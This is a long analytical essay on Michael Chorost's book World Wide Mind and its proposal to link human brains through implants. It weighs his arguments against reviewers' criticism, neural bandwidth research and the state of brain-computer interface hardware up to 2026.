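# Michael Chorost's "World Wide Mind" (2011) and its proposal to link human brains through the Internet

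## The book and its case for joining brains to the Internet

In *World Wide Mind: The Coming Integration of Humanity, Machines, and the Internet*, the American science writer Michael Chorost proposes that people could one day connect their brains through implanted computers and the Internet. The link he imagines would carry perceptions and feelings, so that one person could sense something of what another sees or feels, an ability he calls telempathy. He also thinks that many people linked this way could act together as a higher-level intelligence, the World Wide Mind of the title. The book, published by Free Press in February 2011, mixes reporting on neuroscience and engineering with a memoir of Chorost's search for love. Both strands start from the two computers he already has in his head.

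### Chorost and his implants

Chorost was born with severe hearing loss because his mother had rubella while pregnant. Doctors diagnosed it only when he was three and a half (Thayer, 2013, *Beyond Cyborg Metapathography in Michael Chorost’s Rebuilt to World Wide Mind*). He then wore hearing aids for 33 years. On 7 July 2001, aged 36, he suddenly lost his remaining hearing. Surgeons gave him a cochlear implant, which restores hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve with electrodes in the inner ear, and audiologists switched it on that October. He received a second implant, for his right ear, in 2008.

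A cochlear implant converts sound into electrical pulses rather than making it louder. A processor outside the skull digitises the sound, and a headpiece held on by a magnet sends the digital signals through the skin to the implant, which produces the pulses. The signal is coarse compared with that of a healthy auditory nerve, which has roughly 30,000 fibres. A typical device has about 16 electrodes, which software can make behave like 121, according to Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, a 2017 essay on Elon Musk's brain-implant company.

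Chorost therefore had to learn to hear again. It took him months to interpret what Kirkus Reviews calls "electronic gibberish" as English speech. His audiologists changed the implant's software more than once, and each change altered how everything sounded. He compared the June 2002 upgrade to a television with all its colour dials reset at random. He eventually heard better than he ever had with hearing aids.

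He told this story in *Rebuilt: How Becoming Part Computer Made Me More Human* (2005), which did well enough for him to quit his job and write full time. The experience taught him that a brain can make sense of a crude artificial signal if it has time to practise, and he relies on that lesson throughout the second book. The lesson is limited, though, because his implants feed the auditory nerve, the route sound normally takes, and don't touch the brain itself.

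Chorost's second book grew out of two projects. Shortly after *Rebuilt* appeared, he began attending workshops on communication, intimacy and touch, and he wrote a proposal for a book about them but dropped it as too personal. Around the same time he read *More Than Human* by the technologist Ramez Naam, which described a scheme by the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás to thread thousands of tiny wires into the brain through its blood vessels. Chorost doubted that the wires would work. Later, while reporting for *Wired*, he learned about optogenetics, a method of controlling genetically altered neurons with light. He then combined the two projects, reasoning that a more intimate connection to the brain might allow more intimate relationships between people.

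### What kind of claim the book makes

Chorost calls the book a thought experiment and compares it to Jules Verne's voyage to the moon. On his website he describes its ideas as speculative and "very far from practical realization", and he says he wanted to write a fiction that extrapolates from existing technologies. Verne correctly predicted that people would travel to the moon about a century before they did, but the cannon in his novel would have crushed its passengers. A reader could likewise accept Chorost's idea that brains will be linked while rejecting every device he proposes for doing it.

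The subtitle, however, refers to a "coming" integration, and the book's web page describes a collective consciousness as humankind's next evolutionary step. This goes further than the claim that linked brains would break no known law of physics, which is easy to grant and commits Chorost to very little. To show that linked brains are coming, he has to show that people will want them and that something is pushing technology in that direction.

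In *Why I Walked Away from the Word “Cyborg”*, a 2013 post for the Library of Congress, Chorost counts 157 uses of "cyborg" in *Rebuilt* and one in *World Wide Mind*. He explains that the word had come to belong to transhumanists, who hope to free people from the limits of organic bodies, whereas he was writing about "concrete technologies" and real people. In an academic essay on the rhetoric of both books, Thayer interprets dropping this loaded term as a strategy to get ordinary Internet users to listen to an argument "far more radical" than the one in *Rebuilt*. Both explanations could be true, and Chorost admits that he still uses the word "tactically" in lecture titles. Thayer's essay examines how Chorost gains authority from his own body, so it does not help much in judging whether the proposal would work.

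Reviewers disagreed about how much of Chorost's case to believe. Katherine Bouton of the *New York Times*, among the warmest, called him a visionary in *Imagining a World of Total Connectedness, and Its Consequences* (2011) and said he had convinced her that "we will get there someday", if somewhat later than he thinks. Kirkus Reviews called the book an "adroit overview" and a "stimulating case". Jens Clausen was more guarded in his *New Scientist* review, *Telempathy* (2011), writing that the idea sounds far-fetched but "may not be impossible". Sue Halpern, in *The New York Review of Books*, was the harshest. She called the book "oddly jejune" and Chorost a cheerleader with the zeal of a convert, but she also thought it would be silly to dismiss the merging of people and machines as science fiction.

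### The argument for linking brains

Chorost makes his main case in the first chapter. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People crave dense connection with one another. Chorost points to their phones: the average teenager, he reports, sends and receives 2,272 texts a month.
2. The Internet improves quickly, while human bodies barely change. Computer chips double their number of components about every two years, a trend known as Moore's Law, and Chorost writes that "There is no Moore's Law for human beings."
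3. Separate parts become one mind when fast, massively parallel links join them. His model is the corpus callosum, the bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain.
4. Evolution builds such links through what he calls a push-pull dynamic, in which two systems drive each other's improvement in turn.
5. The next step is therefore an "electronic corpus callosum" between people and the Internet.

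The texting figure works out to about 75 messages a day, which shows that people want some kind of contact. But a text is short, cheap and easy to ignore, and its sender decides what goes into it. A link that transmitted feelings would remove much of that control. Heavy texting might therefore show that people like to keep some distance when they communicate, which would be a poor reason to expect demand for brain implants.

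Chorost himself gives another reason for caution. As Bouton reports, he cites the Harvard psychiatrist John Ratey, who believes that people can become physically addicted to email. On this account, each opened message delivers a little dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, and the effect soon wears off and leaves the person wanting more. Neuroscientists more often associate dopamine with wanting and surprise than with satisfaction, but that fits compulsive checking well enough. Chorost expects "a savage compulsion" with an implant, because checking would take almost no effort and the rewards would still arrive unpredictably. This weakens his first premise, because if compulsion drives part of the traffic, the volume of traffic overstates how much people value the connection.

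Chorost argues that a better-designed technology would bring people back to their bodies and to each other. But his evidence about closeness comes from the workshops, which involved hugs, massage, face-touching and a lot of structured talking, and no technology. He attended seven, became an assistant, and found that his dating life improved. He says the book "depends equally on both" the personal story and the science. Bouton sometimes found it hard to see what the workshop passages had to do with the technology, and often found them "cringe-inducing". Her complaint points to a gap in the argument, because the workshops support the premise that people long for connection but also suggest that an adult can learn to find it without surgery.

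### From repairing hearing to enhancing everyone

Computers improve faster than bodies do, but Halpern objects that Chorost makes a faster Internet seem to leave the human mind behind by treating information as knowledge and facts as intelligence. The proposal also has a practical difficulty, because people can replace a phone every few years, while a computer inside the skull is much harder to exchange. New software improved Chorost's first implant without surgery, but getting a second implant required another operation.

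Halpern's more serious objection is to the step from treating Chorost's deafness to giving everyone implants. Medicine has long distinguished repair, which restores a lost ability, from enhancement, which adds to a normal one. In her view Chorost "bounces over this debate altogether". He writes that because he is already part computer, the thought of a BlackBerry in his head "is not so strange", and that many other people would feel the same. Halpern says it would be "too generous" to call this an argument. She is right that the inference is weak. In 2001 Chorost's alternative to an implant was total deafness, which made an operation and months of confusing noise worth accepting. A healthy person who wants to reach the Internet already has a phone, and so would gain far less from taking the same risks.

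Repair can shade into enhancement, however. Halpern herself mentions a golfer with nearly perfect eyesight who has laser surgery to see the ball better. Implants could spread in the same way, to patients who are progressively less ill. That would be a reasonable argument for the word "coming" in the book's subtitle, but it depends on the operation becoming very safe and on the implant doing something that a phone cannot.

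Halpern also recalls a similar promise from the mid-1980s, when the science writer David Ritchie predicted in *The Binary Brain* that "biochips" would let people plug into a computer's memory and become instant experts in Spanish literature or particle physics. Ritchie described the technology as "just around the corner, if not here already" and thought such devices might appear before the end of the century, but they did not. In Halpern's view, Chorost repeats Ritchie's promise for the same reason, that human brains are too limited to take in the world.

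The failure of an earlier forecast does not prove Chorost wrong, and he can reply that he builds on laboratory methods that researchers were already using in 2011. Still, the comparison is a good reason to distrust the word "coming" in his subtitle. Even Naam, whose book helped set Chorost on this path and who praised *World Wide Mind*, was cautious about timing. In 2017 he told Wait But Why that it might be another 50 years before people began to get implants for reasons other than disability, though he hoped he was wrong.

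### The corpus callosum and the push-pull dynamic

Chorost uses the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibers that connects the brain's two halves, to explain physically how two parts can form one mind. He draws on split-brain patients, whose corpus callosum surgeons have cut, usually to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. In the laboratory, one half of such a patient's brain can respond to a picture that the other half, which usually controls speech, cannot name. Chorost then asks the reader to imagine the two halves communicating only by email. He suggests that they would be two correspondents and no longer one mind. People on the Internet are in that position now, he argues, so joining their minds would require a much denser link.

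Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that a single neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, transmits about 10 bits of information per second. (One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) If each fibre of the corpus callosum carries about that much, the whole bundle carries at least 2 billion bits per second, about 200 million times the roughly 10 bits per second that an expert typist produces. On these rough figures, Chorost is right that email and the corpus callosum are not remotely comparable.

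The split-brain analogy doesn't show that linking two brains would be enough to join two minds, even if cutting the connection within one brain can divide a mind. The halves of a brain develop together from before birth, share one body and one set of memories, and spend years learning to use their connection, while two adults' brains have none of these advantages. Chorost himself practiced for months with a far simpler signal, which suggests that using a link between brains would take a lot of learning. Split-brain patients also each behave much like one person in daily life, and researchers still disagree about whether the operation leaves them with one mind or two.

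Chorost relies on the push-pull dynamic to argue that joining brains to the Internet is coming, not just possible, and it is his weakest premise. The pattern is common in nature. Faster prey favour faster predators, which in turn favour faster prey, but the two animals improve without fusing. Better examples would be cases in which separate organisms did combine, such as the free-living bacteria that became mitochondria, the parts of our cells that supply energy. Natural selection could favour those combinations because the partners came to reproduce together, which people and their phones do not do. Engineers and customers choose what the next phone will be, and they can choose not to implant it. Chorost also expects the push-pull dynamic to weed out totalitarian societies, and a principle applied this broadly does not predict very much.

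### Are fingers and screens the bottleneck?

Chorost's whole argument rests on the assumption that minds have far more to communicate than fingers and screens can carry. Elon Musk later based his brain-implant company, Neuralink, on the same assumption. He complained to Wait But Why in 2017 that a person using a phone is "moving two thumbs very slowly", and argued that people could never integrate closely with artificial intelligence with so little bandwidth. He thought an AI that remained separate from people would be more likely to turn on them, so he wanted an implant fast enough to make it part of them. Chorost had a very different motive, which was to bring human beings closer to each other.

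Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, challenge that picture. They measure how many distinct choices a person can make per second, ignoring variations that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key. A typist at 120 words per minute produces ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the rate is 10 bits per second. Speaking at a comfortable 160 words per minute conveys only 13 bits per second.

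Their best evidence that finger movement is not the bottleneck comes from people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds and then solved it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at nearly 12 bits per second while his hands had little to do. Competitors also spend about as much time looking as turning, but turning should take much longer if movement were the bottleneck.

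The figure of 10 bits per second is a round number. Zheng and Meister's survey includes 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits, 28 to 45 for reading, and 39 for speech by another method of estimation. These differences are tiny compared with the capacity of the eye, whose light-sensitive cells can together transmit more than a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister call the feeling of having a much richer inner life than one can express "the Musk illusion". They argue that a person can have any one of a thousand thoughts in the next second and mistakes this for having them all at once. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that he could use a telephone instead.

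This is a strong objection to the claim that people need implants because typing is slow. It is not conclusive, because every measurement comes from people using their ordinary senses and bodies. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts most of the objection but says there may be a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that no existing test would detect. Jiang expects denser implants to bring early gains, especially for people with damaged nerves or limbs, and then diminishing returns. An implant with more electrodes might record more brain activity, but its user would still need time to form each thought, recognise it as their own and agree to send it.

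The objection is strongest if Chorost wants people to exchange thoughts faster, since Zheng and Meister's results suggest that a brain-to-brain link would gain little over a conversation. But Zheng and Meister counted only tasks with a correct answer. They left out activities such as dancing and dreaming because nobody knows how to measure the information in them, and the same is true of sharing a feeling. Chorost's proposal therefore does not need to be faster than a telephone call, provided that an implant could reproduce one person's experience in another person's brain instead of merely reporting it.

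## The hardware: reading and stimulating neurons with wires and light

To reproduce one person's experience in another's brain, implants would have to record activity in the first brain and stimulate the second. Each participant's implant would need to do both so that the person could send and receive. Chorost calls this implanted computer a rig.

A rig would have to be selective, because neighbouring neurons often do different jobs and making them all fire at once would produce a jumble. It would also need to reach much of the brain, since seeing a face or feeling afraid involves neurons in many regions. And it would have to work safely for years, because few people would accept a new operation every time it failed. No device did all this when Chorost was writing. As he noted in his *Wired* article *Algae and Light Help Injured Mice Walk Again* (2009), implants for paralysed people could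 only read from the brain and cochlear implants could only send signals in. He considered two ways to improve on these devices, one using very thin wires and the other using light.

### Wires through the bloodstream

The idea for the wires came from the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás, whose scheme Chorost had read about in Naam's book. A doctor would insert a catheter, a thin flexible tube, into a blood vessel (in the groin, for example) and push it up towards the brain. The catheter would carry a bundle of nanowires, each less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Past the catheter's tip, the wires would fan out into smaller and smaller vessels until each one reached a capillary. There it would pick up the electrical activity of the few nearest neurons through the vessel wall, and a pulse along the same wire could in principle make those neurons fire.

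Wires in the capillaries could get close enough to almost any neuron to record it without piercing brain tissue. A small electrode can record single neurons only within about 50 micrometres (0.05 mm), according to *Making a case for endovascular approaches for neural recording and stimulation* (Thielen, Xu and colleagues, 2023). The average neuron is less than 20 micrometres from a blood vessel, as Anqi Zhang and Charles Lieber explain in *Physics World*.

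Llinás's team tested only the first part of the plan. In *Neuro-vascular central nervous recording/stimulating system* (2005), Nakao, Llinás and colleagues recorded through the capillaries of spinal cord tissue removed from the body. Their platinum wires detected individual neurons next to the vessels, according to the US National Science Foundation's *Wiring the Brain at the Nanoscale* (2005). This showed that a neuron's signal can pass through a vessel wall to a very thin wire. The team did not thread wires into a living brain, and stimulation remained a proposal.

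Guiding the wires was difficult because the brain's blood vessels have thousands of branches. The team hoped to replace platinum with a conducting polymer that changes shape in an electric field, so that doctors could steer each wire. The polymer wires would also be 20 to 30 times smaller. They would be biodegradable, which the National Science Foundation presented as an advantage for short-term implants, but this would be a serious drawback in a rig that people were supposed to keep for years.

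Chorost doubted the scheme for other reasons. He wondered what would happen if the wires tangled, caused blood clots or poked through the capillary walls. He still included the wires in the book, and Clausen's review lists them, along with optogenetics, as what Chorost needs for telempathy.

Even a successful version would have covered very little of the brain. Chorost describes thousands of wires that each detect a few neurons, or tens of thousands in total, out of about 16 billion in the cortex alone.

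### Controlling neurons with light

Optogenetics looked more promising to Chorost because researchers were already using it in living animals. Neurons don't normally respond to light, so researchers first give them a gene from a single-celled alga that swims when light hits it. The gene carries the instructions for channelrhodopsin, a protein that opens a tiny pore in the cell's outer membrane when blue light strikes it. Charged particles then flow through the pore and set off a signal in the neuron.

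Researchers deliver the gene in a virus stripped of its harmful parts. They inject the virus into the brain, where it enters every neuron in a cubic millimetre or two of tissue. A promoter, a stretch of DNA attached to the gene, switches the gene on in only one type of cell, so only those neurons make the protein and respond to light. An electrode, by contrast, activates whatever is near it. Chorost knew this problem well, since current that spreads past its target is one reason cochlear implants sound fuzzy.

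A second gene, for a protein called halorhodopsin, makes neurons stop firing under yellow light. In a 2009 blog post, *The Performance Artist of Memory*, Chorost stressed that this off switch matters because a neuron's silence also carries information.

The experiment that made the method famous took place at Stanford University in the summer of 2007. Karl Deisseroth's group put the channelrhodopsin gene into the right side of a mouse's motor cortex, which controls the left side of the body, and ran an optical fibre through the animal's skull. The mouse ran in anticlockwise circles when the researchers switched on a blue light and stopped when they switched it off. The New York Times (2007) reported that they did this again with the same result.

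The mouse experiment showed that light could control a living mammal's behaviour quickly and reversibly, but not that it could produce a particular perception. Scientists have used electricity to stimulate the motor cortex and make animals move since 1870, and the advance here was to restrict the effect to one kind of neuron. A rig would also have to target individual neurons within that kind. Researchers have since learned to do this in mice with laser light, but with the animal's head fixed under a large microscope.

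Channelrhodopsin lets light trigger a neuron but does not show what the neuron is doing. To read from the brain, researchers add another gene, for a protein that glows green when the cell fires. The fibre that delivers the light can also collect the glow. Chorost called this "two-way traffic" and thought it could lead to machines that the brain truly interacts with. However, the usual green proteins glow only under blue light, which also triggers channelrhodopsin, so reading a neuron can set it off. Researchers can reduce the problem by switching to light-sensitive proteins that respond to redder light.

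Scale is a harder problem. A human brain has a volume of roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres. If each injection treated one or two cubic millimetres, treating the whole brain would take more than half a million injections. A virus that reached the brain through the bloodstream would avoid these injections, and researchers have made such viruses for mice. But blue light fades within about a millimetre of brain tissue, so the rig would still need light sources throughout the brain.

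### The promise of a Parkinson's treatment

The book also presented optogenetics as medicine. Deisseroth's group had tried to relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease in mice by shining light on cells in the subthalamic nucleus, a structure deep in the brain that helps coordinate movement. Many experts expected this to work, but it had no effect. Two of his students then stimulated neurons near the brain's surface that send signals to that structure, and the mice walked. The team wrote in 2009 that in nearly every case the animals' behaviour became "indistinguishable from normal". Chorost reported in *Wired* that Stanford researchers were already testing a small paddle with four coloured lights in primates, and that they would ask permission to try it in people if all went well.

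Clausen, who works on medical ethics, thought the book oversold this research. He said it presents optogenetics as an imminent Parkinson's therapy with no side effects, and as "low hanging fruit". He called this "at best highly optimistic" and warned that such promises do harm. Some patients had already been disappointed by deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes to ease the symptoms, because they had expected too much of it.

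Chorost had been more careful in his blog post, where he predicted that it would be "quite a while" before anyone tried optogenetics in humans, partly because the method involves infecting brain tissue with viruses. Deisseroth was also cautious. He told Johnson (2009), in *Optogenetics may help explain workings of the brain*, that researchers could use what they learned from animals to design better treatments without putting light into human brains. His mouse experiment, for example, identified which connections to stimulate, and doctors could try to reach those by other means.

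Clausen was right about the timing. Fifteen years after the book appeared, doctors still treat Parkinson's mainly with drugs and electrical stimulation.

### Light in human eyes

Optogenetics has been used in people, but in the eye. In 2021 José-Alain Sahel, Botond Roska and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* on a 58-year-old man blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that destroys the eye's light-sensing cells. They injected one of his eyes with a virus carrying the gene for a protein that made surviving cells in his retina respond to amber light. He wore goggles with a camera that converted the scene in front of him into pulses of amber light. After months of practice he could find and touch objects on a table, though only with the goggles on. The company Nanoscope later ran a randomised trial of a protein sensitive enough to work in ordinary light.

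This is real progress, and it resembles Chorost's own story, because a crude artificial signal became useful once the patient learned to interpret it. But optogenetics is unusually easy to use in the eye, which is small and transparent and can be treated without opening the skull. The signal then travels to the brain along the optic nerve, as usual. This work does not solve the problem of getting genes and light into the whole brain. The ear may benefit next, since researchers in Göttingen are developing a cochlear implant that would use light to stimulate the auditory nerve more precisely.

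### The cochlear implant as a precedent

Chorost says that people once objected to cochlear implants as too risky or strange, just as some now object to brain implants. If brain implants develop as quickly, he argues, people will come to regard them as routine.

The history supports him up to a point, because experts' early doubts did not reliably predict what patients would eventually accept. In the 1960s many scientists who studied hearing thought that a few electrodes could never convey speech, and some feared that the operation would destroy what remained of the inner ear. US regulators approved the first implant for adults in 1984 and one for children in 1990, and by 2022 surgeons had fitted about a million devices.

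But those patients were deaf, and Clausen, like Halpern, does not think the case applies to healthy people. He writes that cochlear implant surgery involves drilling into the skull and carries some risk, but that the therapeutic benefit justifies the risk. Elective brain surgery, he argues, offers no comparable benefit. He thinks children are the most likely early users of Chorost's technology and asks how many parents would agree to the operation, and how many doctors would perform it. The possible harms of opening the skull include bleeding in the brain, infection and meningitis, according to *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface*, a 2026 review.

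There is also a technical reason to doubt the comparison: a rig would depend on increasing the number of electrodes, and cochlear implants succeeded without doing so. The Nucleus, one of the most widely used cochlear implants, had 22 electrodes in the 1980s and still has 22 today. Its results improved because of better software and earlier treatment, without the device reaching many more places in the ear.

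### Electrodes in blood vessels

The closest descendant of Llinás's plan is the Stentrode, made by the company Synchron. It is a stent, a mesh tube that doctors use to hold blood vessels open, with 16 electrodes attached. A doctor inserts it through the jugular vein in the neck and leaves it in a large vein that runs along the top of the brain, next to the motor cortex. A wire connects it to a transmitter under the skin of the chest.

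Llinás was therefore right that electrodes could reach a human brain through its blood vessels. In the first human trial, four people with severe paralysis received the Stentrode and used it with an eye tracker to send emails and texts. *Endovascular approaches to neural interfacing* (Landeira-Suquia, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports no serious adverse events in the following year, and no clots or blocked vessels. These results weaken Clausen's objection a little, because he had open-brain surgery in mind. However, four people are far too few to establish safety. A device that seriously harmed half its users would still harm no one in a group of four about one time in sixteen.

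The Stentrode is also very limited in what it can detect. Its electrodes are about a thousand times as wide as Llinás's thinnest wires, and the brain's tough outer covering, about a third of a millimetre thick, separates them from the cortex. At that distance they pick up the combined activity of large groups of neurons. In *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface*, Chetty, Kacker and colleagues (2025) followed five users with the motor neurone disease ALS at home, three for a year and two for six months. The signals stayed largely stable. Their task was to produce the equivalent of a mouse click by trying to move a hand or an ankle.

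Stimulation from inside a vessel works less well. When researchers tried it with the Stentrode in sheep, almost half the electrodes produced no response, and some of the others may have needed more current than is safe. In a computer model, a rougher electrode coating doubled the distance at which the device could activate neurons, but only to 1.14 millimetres.

Other teams are trying to get into smaller vessels. Anqi Zhang and her colleagues put a flexible probe with 16 electrodes into rat arteries less than a tenth of a millimetre wide and recorded single neurons, which no device inside a blood vessel had done before in a living brain. Huckins explains in *A New Device Records Brain Activity from Inside Blood Vessels* that Zhang could choose between two arteries by changing the thickness of the guidewire, but that this method works at only one fork. Llinás's wires would have to take the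 right turn at many forks in a row. Zhang also had not yet shown that her probe could stimulate neurons.

Chorost's fears about clots and damaged vessels were also reasonable. Another team's stent caused both in rats, probably because it was too wide and stiff for the vessel. Some early Stentrodes failed in sheep when neck movements broke their wires, and on 12 November 2026 Synchron stopped enrolling patients in its second-generation device trial because of a problem with the lead. The company said it had found no safety hazard, according to Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026). Ten people had received the first-generation device, and one had used it for more than five years. If a company with $345 million in funding still struggles with one lead per patient, a plan for thousands of separate wires looks very far off.

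### How far implants have come by 2026

Devices that enter the brain tissue collect far more detail. Surgeons first implanted the NeuroPort, a 96-electrode array, in a paralysed patient in 2004, according to *Brain-computer interface*, a 2026 overview for clinicians. Neuralink's implant, first tested in a person in 2024, has 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads. More than 30 people have joined Neuralink's trials, Huxiu reports, and in November 2026 US regulators approved a pivotal trial, the kind a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. The participants have severe disabilities and use the implant to control computers.

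The durability of these implants is still uncertain. Most of the threads in Neuralink's first recipient pulled out of the brain within weeks, and engineers had to change the software to recover performance. Paradromics (2026), a competitor, announced more than four years of stable recordings, but only in two sheep. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, finds that studies of these implants are small, sometimes count the same patients twice and often lack long-term follow-up. He concludes that nobody should yet treat any type as generally safe. This uncertainty may be acceptable to someone who cannot move or speak, but it is a strong reason not to offer the implants to healthy people.

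Existing two-way implants use electricity. In his *Wired* article Chorost imagined an artificial arm that would take commands from the brain and send back sensations of weight and texture through flashing lights. In 2021 Sharlene Flesher and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had built something close to this with electrodes. A paralysed man controlled a robotic arm with his motor cortex while the researchers stimulated his sensory cortex whenever the robotic hand touched something. The sense of touch roughly halved the time he needed to pick up and move objects. Alexander (2026), in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, describes a stroke patient with an implant, made by the company CorTec, that both stimulated the brain to help recovery and let the patient control a computer.

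Parts of the 2011 account have come true. Electrodes travel to the brain through blood vessels, light-sensitive proteins work in human patients, and some implants both read and stimulate. But each device reaches only a small patch of one brain, and nobody has combined Llinás's coverage with the precision of optogenetics in a person. Even if each of Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes recorded a different neuron, the implant would sample only about one in 16 million cortical neurons. Electrode counts in these human implants grew about tenfold between 2004 and 2024. At that pace, matching the number of neurons in the cortex would take roughly another 140 years.

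The pace could well increase, and a rig might not need an electrode for every neuron. Chorost follows speech with very few. That works because the inner ear arranges its nerve fibres by pitch, so engineers know what each electrode should do. For a memory or a feeling, engineers would first have to find out which neurons matter and what pattern of activity to produce in them.

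## Sending a perception or a feeling from one brain to another

Engineers have no map of where a person's brain stores the idea of a cat, as they do for pitch in the inner ear. Brains form their connections partly by chance and partly through experience, so the neurons that fire when one person sees a cat have no exact counterparts in anyone else. If a computer copied the activity of those neurons to the same positions in a second brain, the second person would probably not experience anything like a cat.

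Chorost proposes to get around this by relying on the concepts people share. Two friends both know what a cat is, so the link between them only needs to convey that one of them is seeing a cat. Each friend's rig can handle the peculiarities of its owner's brain.

### A code for each concept

Chorost uses the word clique for a group of neurons whose joint activity goes with a particular concept, perception or feeling. He uses invariant representation for the pattern of activity that stands for a thing no matter how someone sees it. A sleeping cat and a running cat look very different, yet people immediately recognise both as cats, so some part of the brain's response must stay the same.

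Good evidence for this predates the book. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported in *Nature* on epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. One patient had a neuron that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to the letters of her name. Such a neuron seems to respond to the idea of a person rather than to any particular image.

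Each rig would first have to learn its owner's cliques. Chorost says on his website that software could do this by correlating brain activity with what the person said and did. After the owner had seen enough cats, the rig could identify which neurons tended to fire together at the sight of one.

In Chorost's main example (p. 135), you and a friend are observing each other's visual experiences, and you see a cat on the sidewalk. Your rig detects activity in a large percentage of the neurons that make up your invariant representation of a cat. It sends the letters CAT to your friend's rig, which activates her own invariant representation of a cat. She then sees a cat or, as Chorost corrects himself, a memory of a cat from her own brain. The message leaves out the breed, colour and posture. If Chorost were looking at his own cat, Elvis, his friend might see the one she grew up with.

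The message is small. Three letters allow 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 different codes, so each code carries about 14 bits. A fourth letter would raise the number of codes to 456,976, which is more than enough for anyone's vocabulary. Choosing the breed, colour, posture and activity from 1,000 options each would add only about 40 bits. The hard part would be finding the right neurons for every detail in both brains.

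The small size of the message is a problem for Chorost's larger argument. In his first chapter he treats email as far too thin a link to join two minds, but his rigs exchange something very like a short email. At a rough estimate, the corpus callosum carries 2 billion bits per second. Even if the rigs sent a thousand 14-bit codes per second, they would transmit only about 1/140,000 as much. If Chorost is right about what it takes to join two minds, the short code that makes his link practical would also make it too thin to join them.

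### Telempathy and the police raid

Chorost mainly wants telempathy, the sharing of feelings, and seeing a cat is only a demonstration. He also writes about synthetic perception, in which the link evokes one person's sight or sensation in another, and synthetic memory, in which it does the same with a memory. In dream brainstorming, linked people would look for new ideas together while asleep.

Chorost's fuller example, as Bouton retells it, is a drug raid by four linked police officers. The captain, Tony Vittorio, is in the middle room of three. He senses no fear or arousal from Wilson, in the room on his left, and concludes that Wilson has met nobody. Then he feels a distant thump on his chest because something has hit Sarsen, in the room on the right. Vittorio glimpses a flickering image of a metal barrel and feels Sarsen's shock. He works out how far Sarsen has probably gone into the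 room and where the gunman must be, and fires through the wall. The shots distract the gunman long enough for Sarsen to kill him.

The raid makes a much stronger case for the technology than the cat does. The officers have no time to talk, and Wilson's calm is useful information that he would never think to report. But the scene requires more than a code like the one for CAT could convey. A code for GUN would call up Vittorio's own memory of a gun, which would not show him where the gun in the next room was pointing. He has to infer that, and he fires into a room containing a colleague he cannot see.

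In everyday use, linked colleagues would constantly receive faint impressions from one another, so that when one had a new idea, the others would sense the cluster of concepts around it. Chorost expects this to work alongside ordinary writing and doesn't think it would end language. He also accepts that communication would never be perfect. The signal would trigger an experience shaped by the receiver's own memories, so it would never exactly match the sender's.

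### Would a text message do?

In The New York Review of Books, Halpern replies to the cat example that a friend who got a call, a text or an email would also know about the cat. She would know what it looked like, what it was doing, and that it mattered enough for someone to tell her. Halpern asks whether we want to know every time someone we know sees a cat. Her point about significance is good, because choosing to mention something is part of the message, and a rig that reported everything would lose that part.

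Chorost later conceded most of this. When an interviewer asked whether he was proposing brain-to-brain email, he said there was "no benefit to be gained" by using dangerous surgery to do what typing already does (Weintraub, 2015, *How Technology in Our Bodies Will Make Us 'More Than Human'*). He said the risk might be justified if it let people know another person's feelings or physical sensations, "which is something we have no way of doing now". He suggested that soldiers could know where their teammates were and whether anyone was injured without looking round. This example is weak because a radio tracker and a chest sensor could supply both facts. He also said the technology was decades away, "maybe centuries".

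Clausen asked why anyone should want a global emotional network, though he conceded that the question might be daft, since he had no Facebook account. One plausible answer is that words convey some feelings badly. A doctor who asks patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10 cannot tell whether one patient's 7 is another's 4, and would learn a lot from feeling the pain directly.

But Chorost's code would not solve the doctor's problem. If the patient's rig sent "pain, 7", the doctor's rig would produce the doctor's own idea of a 7. The code works between differently wired brains by leaving out whatever is peculiar to the sender, but when the message is a feeling, that may be what the receiver wants to know. Measuring the pain directly could help with its intensity. In 2013 Tor Wager and colleagues described a pattern in brain scans that tracked how much pain people felt from heat, even in people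 whose scans they had not used to find the pattern. A rig might therefore set the level of the doctor's pain fairly well, but nobody could check that it felt the same as the patient's.

Knowing that someone is afraid is also different from being afraid. Vittorio needs to notice Sarsen's shock and still think clearly about where to aim. If the rig made him feel the full shock, it could disable him at the worst moment. If it sent only a faint version, a warning tone might work as well.

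### Mistaken memories and mistaken senders

The physics blog Backreaction raised a different worry, that a receiver could mistake a sent memory for one of her own. The book itself discusses confabulation, in which people invent explanations or memories without knowing it. In a famous example, the psychologist Michael Gazzaniga tested a split-brain patient, showing a snowy scene to the half of the brain that could not speak and a chicken's claw to the half that could. The patient's left hand pointed to a picture of a shovel. When Gazzaniga asked why, the patient, who could not report seeing any snow, said that a shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

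Someone whose rig had just activated her memory of a cat could do much the same. She would have a vivid thought with no obvious cause and might explain it by deciding she had been thinking about cats.

In 2013 Steve Ramirez, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had used optogenetics to give mice a false memory. While a mouse explored one box, they tagged the active neurons so that light could reactivate them. The next day they put the mouse in a second box and shocked its feet while using light to reactivate those neurons. The mouse froze in fear when they returned it to the first box, where it had never been shocked.

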